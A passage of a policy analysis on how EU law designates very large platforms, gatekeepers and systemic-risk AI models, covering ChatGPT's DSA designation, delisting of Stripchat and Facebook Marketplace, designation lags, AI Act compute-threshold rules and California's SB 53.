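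The Commission's reading seems sound for the search function. The phrase "in any format" allows a written answer instead of a page of links, and the definition doesn't require a service to do only one thing. OpenAI's own conduct also supports this reading. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that since 2024 the company had treated ChatGPT in its transparency reports as subject to the DSA's general rules for search engines. That makes it hard for OpenAI to deny that ChatGPT is a search engine once it has enough users to be designated.

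The Commission adopted this reading when it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The Commission says OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

### What the designation covers

The figure of 159.1 million excludes people in the EU who chat with ChatGPT without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that most people use the product this way, and that the Commission itself calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". The decision does not appear to separate the search function from the rest. The Commission took a similar approach to Snapchat, which is on the list for its social network and not for its private messages.

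It is therefore unclear whether the new duties also cover ordinary conversations. Suppose a teenager asks ChatGPT for advice about an eating disorder. The exchange clearly counts as part of the search engine if the model looks up websites before it answers, but it may not if the model answers from what it learned in training, even though the advice and the danger could be the same.

Article 34(1) may narrow this gap. It requires a provider to assess risks from the design and functioning of its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think that the chat function could count as one. Even if it does not, they argue, OpenAI has to examine how the underlying model selects, ranks and cites sources for search answers. The assessment would then cover the model's training data and design, at least as far as they affect search. The Commission has yet to show how broadly it will apply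 Article 34(1), because OpenAI's first risk assessment is not due until January 2027.

The designation also gives outsiders new ways to study ChatGPT. Approved researchers can request internal data to investigate systemic risks, and other researchers have a right to the service's publicly accessible data. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the DSA's data access rules to examine whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites, and researchers could now examine the same question for ChatGPT. OpenAI will also have to publish an archive of the advertisements on its service, having announced advertising for Europe only weeks before the designation.

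The designation does not cover other uses of OpenAI's models. If another company builds an OpenAI model into its customer-service software, those conversations are not part of ChatGPT. A new model that OpenAI is testing internally is also excluded, however capable it is. The DSA regulates services that the public uses, so it cannot by itself provide a list of companies that develop dangerous models.

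The Commission could bring ChatGPT under the DSA only because OpenAI had added a search function. A chatbot with 159.1 million users but no web access might have stayed off the list. OpenAI is unlikely to remove such a popular feature to escape the DSA, but a legal category that depends on one feature is a weak basis for regulating a whole product.

### Why the DMA still has no category for generative AI

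The same question came up in the Commission's first review of the DMA, which it completed in April 2026. It had to consider whether to extend the list of core platform services, and it had asked specifically about AI. More than 450 contributions arrived from companies, researchers, campaign groups and individuals. Kirkwood reports that cloud computing and AI attracted the most comment, and that opinions on generative AI fell into three groups:

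- some respondents thought that the DMA already covered AI features inside gatekeepers' products, so the Commission only had to enforce it;
- others wanted a new category for generative AI, for instance to stop gatekeepers from favouring their own AI services;
- a smaller group opposed regulation as premature.

The Commission decided not to add a category. It argued that major amendments would be premature because the DMA's obligations had applied to gatekeepers for only about two years. It also concluded that the DMA could not deal with every competition problem in AI and that ordinary competition law would sometimes work better. It was already using competition law to investigate how Google uses online content for its AI search summaries, and had opened proceedings over Meta's policy of keeping other companies' chatbots off WhatsApp.

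Existing DMA rules can also address part of the problem. The Commission has started to specify how Google must give rival AI services the same access to Android phone features as its own services. This helps AI developers that compete with a gatekeeper, but it puts no duties on developers that are not gatekeepers.

The Open Markets Institute called the review a missed opportunity, objecting that the Commission committed to no concrete measures while gatekeepers were quickly gaining power at every level of the AI industry. It wanted the Commission to immediately designate the dominant AI assistants as virtual assistants, a core platform service already in the DMA. It also wanted a formal investigation into whether the law needs new categories, such as foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other AI products.

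The two sides disagree less about virtual assistants than this suggests, because the Commission is itself assessing whether some AI services belong in that category. The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that processes requests or questions and uses them to give access to other services or control physical devices. A chatbot that only answers questions would probably fall outside this definition, but one that books a flight or orders groceries through another company's service fits it well. More chatbots will therefore meet the definition as they gain such abilities.

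The Commission's caution is reasonable for a law that had little enforcement history, but adding a category is so slow that waiting could leave a new kind of service outside the law for years. Under Article 19, the Commission first investigates whether the service belongs on the list, which it aims to do within 18 months. It can then propose an amendment, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve. The DMA took 21 months from proposal to adoption. If an amendment took as long, adding a category would take more than three years, and a company would then have to meet the thresholds within it.

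Qualitative designation under Article 3(8) can make up for having too few users, but it applies only to companies that provide a core platform service. A company that only sold other businesses access to an AI model might have enormous influence and still fall outside the DMA, unless the Commission could classify its product as cloud computing or another core platform service.

Broad definitions reduce this problem. The phrase "in any format" in the definition of a search engine let the Commission include ChatGPT without an amendment, although the legislators who wrote it were not thinking of ChatGPT. A law on AI depends just as much on its opening definition. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold, but only if it is a general-purpose AI model.

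## How are the lists kept current, and how late do they run?

Services change in size and design after the Commission lists them. The DSA handles this with a mechanical rule for removing them from the list. The DMA gives the Commission more room for judgement but also sets a schedule for reviewing its decisions.

### The rules for leaving

Under Article 33(5) of the DSA, which legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines* reproduces, the Commission must end a service's designation if the service stays below the threshold of 45 million users for "an uninterrupted period of one year". It must do so even if it still thinks the service is dangerous, just as it must designate a service that reaches the threshold. The stricter duties continue for four months after the designation ends.

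Providers publish six-month averages, so a year below the threshold normally means two figures in a row under 45 million users. The DSA does not schedule reviews of individual designations, but the Commission has a reason to check them whenever new figures come out.

Article 4 of the European Union's DMA, by contrast, lets the Commission change or repeal a designation at any time if the facts have changed substantially or the original decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can do this at the company's request or on its own initiative.

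Article 4 also requires the Commission to review, at least every three years, whether each gatekeeper still meets the three general requirements and whether its list of services needs changing. At least once a year, the Commission must check whether any new companies meet the requirements. A gatekeeper must keep complying during a review.

In October 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, proposed a review every four years instead of the two in the previous draft, according to Agence Europe's *DMA, EU Council Presidency continues work on gatekeepers' obligations*. The final law requires a review every three years. In the United Kingdom, by contrast, a designation under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 expires after five years unless the regulator investigates again and renews it.

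### Has the three-year review taken place?

The Commission designated the first six gatekeepers on 5 September 2023, so it had to review them by 5 September 2026. It does not appear to have announced any result by early December.

The European Commission's annual report on the DMA for 2025 describes only one review of an existing designation, the review of Facebook Marketplace that Meta had requested. The European Commission's *Report on the Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) examines whether the law as a whole is working. It does not go through the gatekeepers one by one, so it is not the three-year review. In a footnote, the Commission promises to continue checking whether any listed services should be "un-designated".

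The Commission may still have met its deadline. Article 4 requires a formal decision only if the review finds that the facts have changed, so a review that found nothing new could have ended without an announcement, and outsiders could not tell this from no review at all. Nobody seriously doubts that Alphabet is still a gatekeeper, but the review should also cover each of its eight listed services, and it is less obvious that all of them still belong on the list. Requiring the Commission to publish the result even when nothing changes would add little work and would let outsiders check that it had done the review.

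The yearly check for new gatekeepers is also hard to see. The annual report covers Apple's notifications and the investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, but it does not describe a separate search for new companies. The cloud investigations show that the Commission looks beyond the services companies notify, although Amazon and Microsoft were already on its list.

### Stripchat

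So far one service has left each list, in both cases at the company's request. This is unsurprising, because a company that has shrunk has the data to prove it and a reason to act quickly.

The Commission added the porn site Stripchat to the DSA list in December 2023, and the site's extra duties began on 21 April 2024, according to EUbusiness. Its reported audience then fell to just under 20 million EU users a month between June and November 2024, according to heise online.

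The Commission had reason to be careful with such numbers. Biometric Update's *Adult content sites maneuver to escape VLOP designation under EU's DSA* reports that Stripchat's operator, Technius, published figures below the threshold after the designation, and that several outside sources contradicted them. But in July 2024 Similarweb, the traffic-measurement company whose data Technius had used in its first declaration, revised its figures for the site.

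The Commission ended Stripchat's designation on 27 May 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission opens investigations to safeguard minors from pornographic content under the DSA*, the Commission had concluded that the platform's audience had been below the threshold for an uninterrupted year. The duties that came with the designation ended four months later, in late September.

Stripchat therefore had the extra duties for about 17 months. The Commission's finding implies that its audience had been below the threshold since at least May 2024, which covers about 16 of those months.

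Technius's lawyers said that the designation had a "massive negative legal effect", because the company had to pay supervisory fees and face an investigation. Technius still faced both after the Commission removed Stripchat from the list. On the day of the removal, the Commission opened formal proceedings against Stripchat over the protection of minors, and it issued preliminary findings in March 2026, according to the European Commission's list. In November 2025, two months after the duties had ended, the Commission adopted another decision on Stripchat's fee. Technius challenged that decision in court in February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Technius filed lawsuit seeking annulment of decision imposing supervisory fees to Stripchat* (2026).

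It makes sense for the investigation to continue. Otherwise a provider that had broken the rules could escape the consequences by shrinking.

### Facebook Marketplace

Marketplace left the DMA list because Meta changed the service. In December 2023 and January 2024, Meta took additional measures to keep businesses off it. On 5 March 2024, two days before the DMA compliance deadline, Meta asked the Commission to remove Marketplace from the list. The Commission agreed on 23 April 2025, more than 13 months later, because Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024.

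Part of this wait comes from the threshold, which covers a whole financial year. The Commission could not have a complete figure for 2024 until the year was over. Marketplace's duties did not continue for another four months after the decision, as Stripchat's did.

The Commission could have avoided much of the trouble by using more recent facts in its original decision. It counted "power sellers" as business users, defining them as sellers who posted at least 28 listings in a month, at least 80% of them in the same category. Marketplace had more than 100,000 power sellers in each year from 2020 to 2022. But on 31 July 2023 Meta limited sellers to 20 listings a month in any one category, and five in some, so nobody could meet the definition any more.

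The Commission knew about the new limits because Meta had announced them in its notification and confirmed on 3 August that they were in force. The decision nevertheless described them as future changes, and the Commission maintained that it should look only at the years 2020 to 2022.

The General Court's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026) rejected this reasoning. The three-year period matters for the user thresholds, but the Commission must classify a service based on the facts on the day of its decision. The Commission had given up its original position on this point by the time of the hearing. The ruling makes a list more accurate at the start, but it also means a company can change the relevant facts about its service before the Commission decides. Companies must report such changes without undue delay.

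The Commission called the judgment's impact "limited" because Marketplace was already off the list, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission expects "limited" impact following cancellation of Meta's designation as gatekeeper* (2026). The judgment made a larger difference to Meta, because an annulment cancels the designation from the beginning and can support a claim for damages. The earlier removal applied only from the day of that decision, so it left in place the 13 months in which Meta had to follow the DMA's rules for Marketplace.

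### Why leaving the DSA list takes so long

A single user count above the threshold is enough to put a service on the DSA list, but the service comes off only after its counts have stayed below the threshold for a year. This keeps services near the threshold from moving on and off the list.

Suppose a service reports 46, 44, 46 and 44 million users in four successive half-years. Under the actual rule, it joins the list once and stays on it. If one low figure ended a designation, the service would join and leave twice in two years. It would have four months to prepare each time it joined, so it would spend little of those two years under the stricter duties and might never complete a yearly audit.

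Several services are close enough to the threshold for this to matter. Roblox would fall below 45 million if it lost 3.5% of its reported users. XNXX's reported audience fell from 77 million to 46 million within months, according to heise online, and the Commission's list now shows exactly 45 million. PPC Land (2026) describes these as the two thinnest margins on the list.

The rule also makes evasion harder. A provider might be able to push one half-yearly figure below the threshold, for instance by postponing an advertising campaign, but keeping its figures down for a whole year would mean giving up real business.

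The drawback is that a service with a lasting drop in users keeps the duties for at least 16 months, counting the year below the threshold and the four months after the decision. Its supervisory fee should fall with its user numbers, but the cost of its yearly audit probably falls much less.

The one-year rule seems reasonable for a service with 44 million users, because it keeps the list stable. It is harder to justify for a service that has permanently lost most of its audience. Legislators could have kept the rule for services near the threshold and let a service leave sooner if its audience fell below, say, half the threshold.

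Under the DMA, by contrast, leaving the list can be quicker than returning to it. The Commission removed Marketplace based on one year's figures. If businesses returned, Marketplace would have to exceed both user thresholds for three years before the presumption applied again. This suits a law about entrenched power, because a service that businesses have abandoned has little of that power left.

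### Measuring the lag

Designation lag, the time between a service first meeting the criterion and its designation, is difficult to measure. The Commission's list gives user numbers for Temu, Reddit and Roblox without saying which months they cover, so the table can give only an upper limit for Temu's lag and no figure for the other two. The dates on which Shein's and Temu's duties began are based on the assumption that the Commission notified each company on the day it was designated.

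| Service | Earliest dated evidence of 45 million users | Designation | Start of duties | Months from evidence to designation | Months from evidence to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shein | February 2024, when it reported 108 million | 26 April 2024 | Late August 2024 | 2 | 6 |
| Temu | None; the marketplace opened in April 2023, and the list shows an undated 75 million | 31 May 2024 | End of September 2024 | At most 14, counted from the opening | At most 18 |
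| WhatsApp's Channels | 30 June 2025 at the latest, the end of a half-year that averaged 51.7 million | 26 January 2026 | Mid-May 2026 | At least 7 | At least 10½ |
| ChatGPT | 30 September 2025, the end of a half-year that averaged 120.4 million | 31 August 2026 | Around 1 January 2027 | 11 | 15 |
| Reddit | None; the list shows an undated 57.2 million | 31 August 2026 | Around 1 January 2027 | Unknown | Unknown |
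| Roblox | None; the list shows an undated 46.6 million | 31 August 2026 | Around 1 January 2027 | Unknown | Unknown |

The true lags are probably longer than the known ones, because a service may pass the threshold well before anyone publishes evidence of it. Shein opened its marketplace to outside sellers in June 2023 and could have had 45 million users long before February 2024. WhatsApp's Channels may have passed the threshold in an earlier half-year.

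The Commission could make the lag much easier to check by dating each figure and keeping the old ones on the page. It updates the list when it designates a service, but the details are not always consistent. PPC Land noticed that on 31 August 2026 the Commission's press release named the Irish regulator as Reddit's national supervisor, while the list named the Dutch one, as it still did in November.

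### Where the time goes

ChatGPT is the best case for separating the causes of delay because OpenAI published user figures both below and above the threshold. ChatGPT's search function averaged 41.3 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2025 and 120.4 million in the following six months. If growth was steady, it gained about (120.4 − 41.3) / 6 = 13.2 million users a month.

When an audience grows at a steady rate, its six-month average equals its size at the middle of the period, so the average lags by three months. The 41.3 million average would therefore match ChatGPT's audience around the start of January 2025. At 13.2 million new users a month, the audience would have passed 45 million about a week later, and the six-month average would have passed that level in early April.

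| Cause of delay | Approximate period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| The six-month average catches up with the audience | January to April 2025 | 3 months |
| OpenAI's next half-yearly figure comes out | April to October 2025 | 6 months |
| The Commission assesses the service and decides | October 2025 to August 2026 | 10 months |
| OpenAI prepares to comply | September to December 2026 | 4 months |

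So almost two years pass between the month when ChatGPT's search function probably reached 45 million users and the start of the stricter duties. The first date is an estimate, since growth was almost certainly uneven, but an error of a month or two would not change the gap much.

The three months of averaging are the easiest to defend, since they prevent one unusually busy month from putting a service on the list. The four months for compliance are also reasonable, because the provider has to finish its first risk assessment in that time.

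The Commission could have shortened the six-month wait for a new figure by using Article 24(3), which lets it ask a provider for a current one. OpenAI's average of 41.3 million was only 8% below the 45 million threshold and nearly four times its previous figure. A request in May 2025 would probably have produced a number above the threshold, five months before OpenAI published one.

The largest part of the delay was the Commission's assessment. The number of users was no longer in doubt, but the Commission had to decide whether a chatbot could be a search engine. WhatsApp raised a milder version of the same problem, because the Commission had to separate Channels from private messages. Foo and Rasmussen (2026) report that the Commission said on 15 January that it was considering the designation and announced its decision 11 days later. Most of the seven months had passed before the 15 January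 statement, which was the first public step.

### Is the process fast?

In November 2025 the European Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) cited Shein and Temu as evidence that the process allows "fast and effective designation". Shein supports the claim, because two months is quick for a decision with such heavy consequences, especially as the marketplace had been open for less than a year. Temu is weaker evidence, because the lag could have been up to 14 months.

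The first group of services designated also supports the claim. Amazon published its first statement on user numbers on 17 February 2023, according to CURIA's *Amazon EU Sarl* (2025), and the Commission designated Amazon's store just over two months later, on 25 April.

The later cases do not fit this pattern. When the Commission published its report, neither ChatGPT nor WhatsApp was on the list, although OpenAI's figure of 120.4 million had been public for about a month and the half-year in which WhatsApp's Channels averaged 51.7 million users had ended more than four months earlier. The Commission added WhatsApp two months later and ChatGPT nine months later. The process seems to be fast only when a service clearly belongs in one of the law's categories, which is a serious limitation for a law that has to deal with new kinds of service.

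A deadline like the DMA's 45 working days would probably have helped. If it had run from the end of October 2025, the Commission would have had to decide on ChatGPT by early January 2026, almost eight months before it did. The legal question was difficult, but the Commission had plenty of warning. Legislators could also allow a longer investigation for doubtful cases, as the DMA does, provided it has a firm end date.

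While the Commission was deciding, ChatGPT was already subject to the DSA's ordinary duties. Its reported search audience grew by about a third during that time. According to PPC Land, OpenAI began showing advertisements to some European users in August 2026. If the Commission had met its own target of the end of March, the stricter duties would have begun around the end of July, and OpenAI would have had to consider whether its advertisements needed a risk assessment first.

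Designation is also only the start of enforcement. The Commission opened proceedings against Temu five months after designating it, issued preliminary findings in July 2025 and fined it €200 million on 28 May 2026 for failing to properly assess the risks from illegal products. By then Temu had been selling in the EU for about three years, at most 14 months of them before its designation and two years after it.

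## Which AI laws already identify frontier developers, and how?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 works much like the DMA but covers AI models. It presumes that a model above a numerical threshold belongs in a stricter category, lets the developer argue that it does not, allows the Commission to add models below the threshold, and requires a public list. California and New York also use thresholds, but they leave developers to determine whether the definitions cover them. A White House accord of September 2026 has no threshold and covers only the companies that signed it.

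### How a model enters the AI Act's strictest category

The AI Act lists models, but the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. The law starts with general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP.

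Models with systemic risk are the top tier of this group. *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, places a model in this tier if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

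The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. The DMA allows two months. Developers reserve computing capacity long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins.

Suppose a developer reserves 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and the developer expects to achieve 40% of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run will take roughly 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 = 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer therefore knows before training starts that the run will use about six times the threshold. The developer's notification would state the figure to two significant digits and explain the calculation. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold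 must keep tracking the total, because later training can push the model over it.

The stricter duties begin when a model meets the condition, whether or not the Commission has reacted, so there is no designation lag for a developer that counts honestly. Under the DSA and the DMA, the stricter duties begin only after the Commission makes a decision. The list only records which models are in the category, so publishing it late mainly leaves the public uninformed.

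However, the law applies only to models on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release. A developer that uses its best model only internally may therefore have nothing to list. The European Commission narrows this gap by treating some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when a company relies on the model for processes essential to a service it sells.

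### What counts as training compute?

The DSA still has no common method for counting users. The AI Act has non-binding guidance on counting compute, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. Under the guidance, providers should generally count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the main training run, later fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10 would count the computation used to generate all 100.

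According to the European Commission, a provider may leave out the computation for:

- evaluating the model or deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- research that only taught the developer's staff how to train more efficiently;
- synthetic data that anyone can access;
- auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers during training;
- the original training of a model from which the new one learns by distillation.

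Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. Suppose one company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a second company trains a smaller model on its answers, using 4 × 10^24 FLOP, including the compute for generating those answers. The smaller model may have much of the first one's ability, but it falls well below the threshold, so its developer does not have to notify anyone. If the same company makes both models, it is less clear whether it must notify for the smaller one, because the guidelines define a single model broadly and mention distillation as one reason the boundaries are hard to draw.

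Providers can estimate the total from either the use of their chips or the model's design, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. This margin is practical for a forecast, but it leaves some doubt about which models cross the threshold. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may in fact use up to 1.04 × 10^25, which would put the model over. The same doubt applies to any honest estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25. Few frontier models are likely to be that close, since their developers often train far above the threshold. The margin matters more for smaller developers approaching the threshold for the first time.

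### When does a changed model count as a new one?

A list of models needs a rule for what counts as a separate model. The European Commission treats everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run, the first and most general stage of training, as the same model. If a company releases three versions from the same run, the list would need only one entry, whatever the company calls them. This keeps the number of notifications down, but it also means that a company can release a much more capable version without a new notification.

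A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model is too, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission.

If the second company does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the limit for modifying a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For an original trained with 10^26 FLOP, a company that knows the figure can use ten times as much compute before it becomes a provider as one that does not. An original developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore bring more companies into the strict category.

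The one-third rule also leaves a small gap. Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 is above the threshold, but the addition is only 31% of the original, so the company would not normally become a provider. The original developer is not responsible for the change either. The Commission describes the fraction as indicative, so it could still decide that such a modification changed the model significantly. It acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications met the criterion.

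### Arguing that a model does not belong

Article 52(2) of the AI Act closely follows the DMA's rebuttal clause. A provider may include in its notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The European Commission says the arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question, the same standard that ByteDance failed to meet under the DMA.

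The obvious argument is that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The provider should support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training is not complete. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's design, training data and expected use of tools. The provider cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission considers safeguards a way of managing systemic risk, not evidence that the risk is absent. This seems right, because exempting a model for its safeguards would remove the duty to maintain them.

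The law compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the case for exempting it grows stronger as newer models improve. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could have been among the best in 2024, but a new model trained with the same amount of compute would probably be well behind in late 2026. The Commission says it will take into account how far a model exceeds the threshold. But Article 52 provides for these arguments only at the time of notification, so a provider whose model was at the frontier then has no scheduled opportunity to seek an exemption once the model has fallen behind.

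The Commission must show the provider a draft before rejecting its arguments, and must give reasons for the final decision. Article 52 sets no deadline, whereas the DMA sets one of 45 working days. But unlike a company in a DMA market investigation, the provider gains nothing from delay, because the stricter duties apply until it learns that the Commission has accepted its arguments.

### Adding a model that the number misses

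The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. It must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII, which the unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or a substitute such as cost or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, for instance text, images or biological sequences;
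- benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU's internal market;
- the number of registered end users.

The annex doesn't weight its criteria, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment. In a separate answer, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that run AI agents. This gives the Commission a way to cover a model like o1-mini, whose ability came partly from computation after training.

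Only the criterion on reach has a numerical threshold. The AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The DMA uses the same number, but it counts only businesses active during the year and also requires 45 million end users. Read literally, the AI Act's threshold is much easier to meet. If a cloud provider with 50,000 registered business customers in the EU added a small model to its catalogue, the model could meet the threshold on its first day, before any customer had tried it. That would satisfy only one of the seven criteria, though, and the provider would not have to notify the Commission. The Commission's research service has published an outside study of this criterion, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues,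 2025).

As under the DMA, somebody has to notice a model below the threshold. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, who also advise on how to classify and evaluate models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send an alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must name the provider's point of contact and give facts and reasons. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) also requires a simple majority of the panel's members to vote for the alert, or at least 31 if all 60 seats are full.

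The panel is a useful addition because the DMA lets three member states ask for an investigation but gives no independent body the job of looking for companies missing from the list. Experts who work with AI models are more likely than a national ministry to notice that a small model performs unusually well. However, an alert does not oblige the Commission to designate the model, and 31 votes may take time to collect.

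If the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the duties begin when it informs the provider. The lag that affects the DSA can therefore also affect models that the compute threshold misses.

### How a model leaves

After six months, the provider of a model designated under Annex XIII may ask the Commission to reconsider. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 does not require the Commission to review a designation without a request, whereas the DMA requires a review every three years.

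The main way for a model over the threshold to lose its classification is a change in the threshold itself. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, without a new law, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance because developers need less compute to reach the same ability. In an answer, the European Commission mentions adjusting the number and adding further thresholds as options. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would remove the classification from every model between the old and new thresholds at once, including any that were still dangerous, unless the Commission designated those individually.

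Neither the DSA nor the DMA gives the Commission this much freedom over the thresholds. The AI Act's legislators evidently expected their threshold to become outdated quickly. The Commission had not used this power as of 27 July 2026, when the official text still had the original threshold of 10^25.

### Where is the AI Act's list?

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. It sets no date for publication. By early December 2026, sixteen months after the duties began to apply, the Commission does not appear to have published the list. It has, however, published a first list of more than 180 organisations that had signed its voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

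The Commission has not disclosed who has notified it or how many models the notifications cover. Providers that were training or planning such a model on 2 August 2025 had two weeks from that date to notify. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says only that the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, had received information and held technical discussions with providers, and that "most of the relevant providers" had signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. That last statement implies that the Commission knew who the relevant providers were.

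The strongest sign of an internal list came on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office must therefore have already sorted the companies into two groups. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies, but commissioner Henna Virkkunen did not say which ones, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In September, the Commission also declined to say which model versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

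Outsiders have had to rely on substitutes for an official list. In July 2025, The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as makers of models under the new rules, but did not separate general-purpose models from those with systemic risk. The list of the code's signatories is another rough guide. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, notes that most leading Western developers had signed but Meta had not. The law still applies to Meta's models, so the signatory list omits a company that probably belongs on the official one.

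Researchers have a similar problem with the lighter duties, such as the requirement that every provider of a general-purpose model publish a summary of its training data. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, found 39 summaries and thought another 20 were missing (AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026)). It had to work out for itself which models needed one. An official list would settle that question for the top tier and let competitors, journalists and researchers point out omissions, as they can with the DSA list.

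Confidentiality is a weak excuse for the delay. A developer that notifies the Commission of a model before training it may reasonably want the model kept off the public list, since an entry would reveal its plans to rivals. That reason ends once the model is on sale, and the Commission could then publish the model's name without revealing how much compute was used to build it.

No rebuttal or designation under Article 52 seems to have become public either, although the Commission has been able to decide such cases since August 2025. If it accepted a rebuttal, the public might learn of it only from the company. Under the DMA, by contrast, the Commission announces which services stay off the list and explains why, and Opera was able to challenge one of those decisions in court.

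### What enforcement adds

For the first year, the Commission could not fine a developer that failed to notify. Since 2 August 2026 it can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, test a model itself, require the provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Cornelißen reported that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly mentioned recall as an option for extreme cases in September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

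The power to demand information matters most for the accuracy of the list, because the AI Office can ask a developer how much compute a model took instead of waiting for a notification. Mätzler writes that the Office has also set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a reporting channel for companies that build products on others' models. An employee who knows the size of a training run could therefore expose a missing notification that an outsider could only suspect.

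The AI Office has few people for this work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that it has more than 140 staff, just over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. They must also follow up serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A small office is likely to concentrate on well-known developers, and a list is partly meant to identify the lesser-known ones.

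### California leaves it to the developer

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It regulates companies and has two tiers. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A model with one trillion parameters would reach that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens of text. Later fine-tuning and other major modifications count towards the total.

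A large frontier developer must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only these companies have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a report on each new frontier model they release and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

The revenue test exempts small companies from the heavier duties, but it measures sales rather than technical ability. A start-up that had raised $5 billion and trained one of the world's best models would not be a large frontier developer if it had not yet sold anything. The test also creates a delay, though a much shorter one than the DMA's three-year condition. A company that earned its first $500 million by March 2026 would enter the higher tier only in January 2027.

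SB 53 does not require a company to tell the state that it meets the definition of a frontier developer, and it does not create a list. The state and the public can see which companies publish the required documents. If a company publishes nothing, they cannot tell whether it is breaking the law or is not covered by it, which is the same "null compliance" problem New York had with its earlier AI policy. The problem is less serious for the largest developers, because it is widely known that companies like OpenAI and Google train very large models.

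The law has a better procedure for keeping its definitions current. Every year from January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. Only the legislature can change the thresholds, so amendments are slower than the EU's delegated acts allow.

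### New York adds a filing duty

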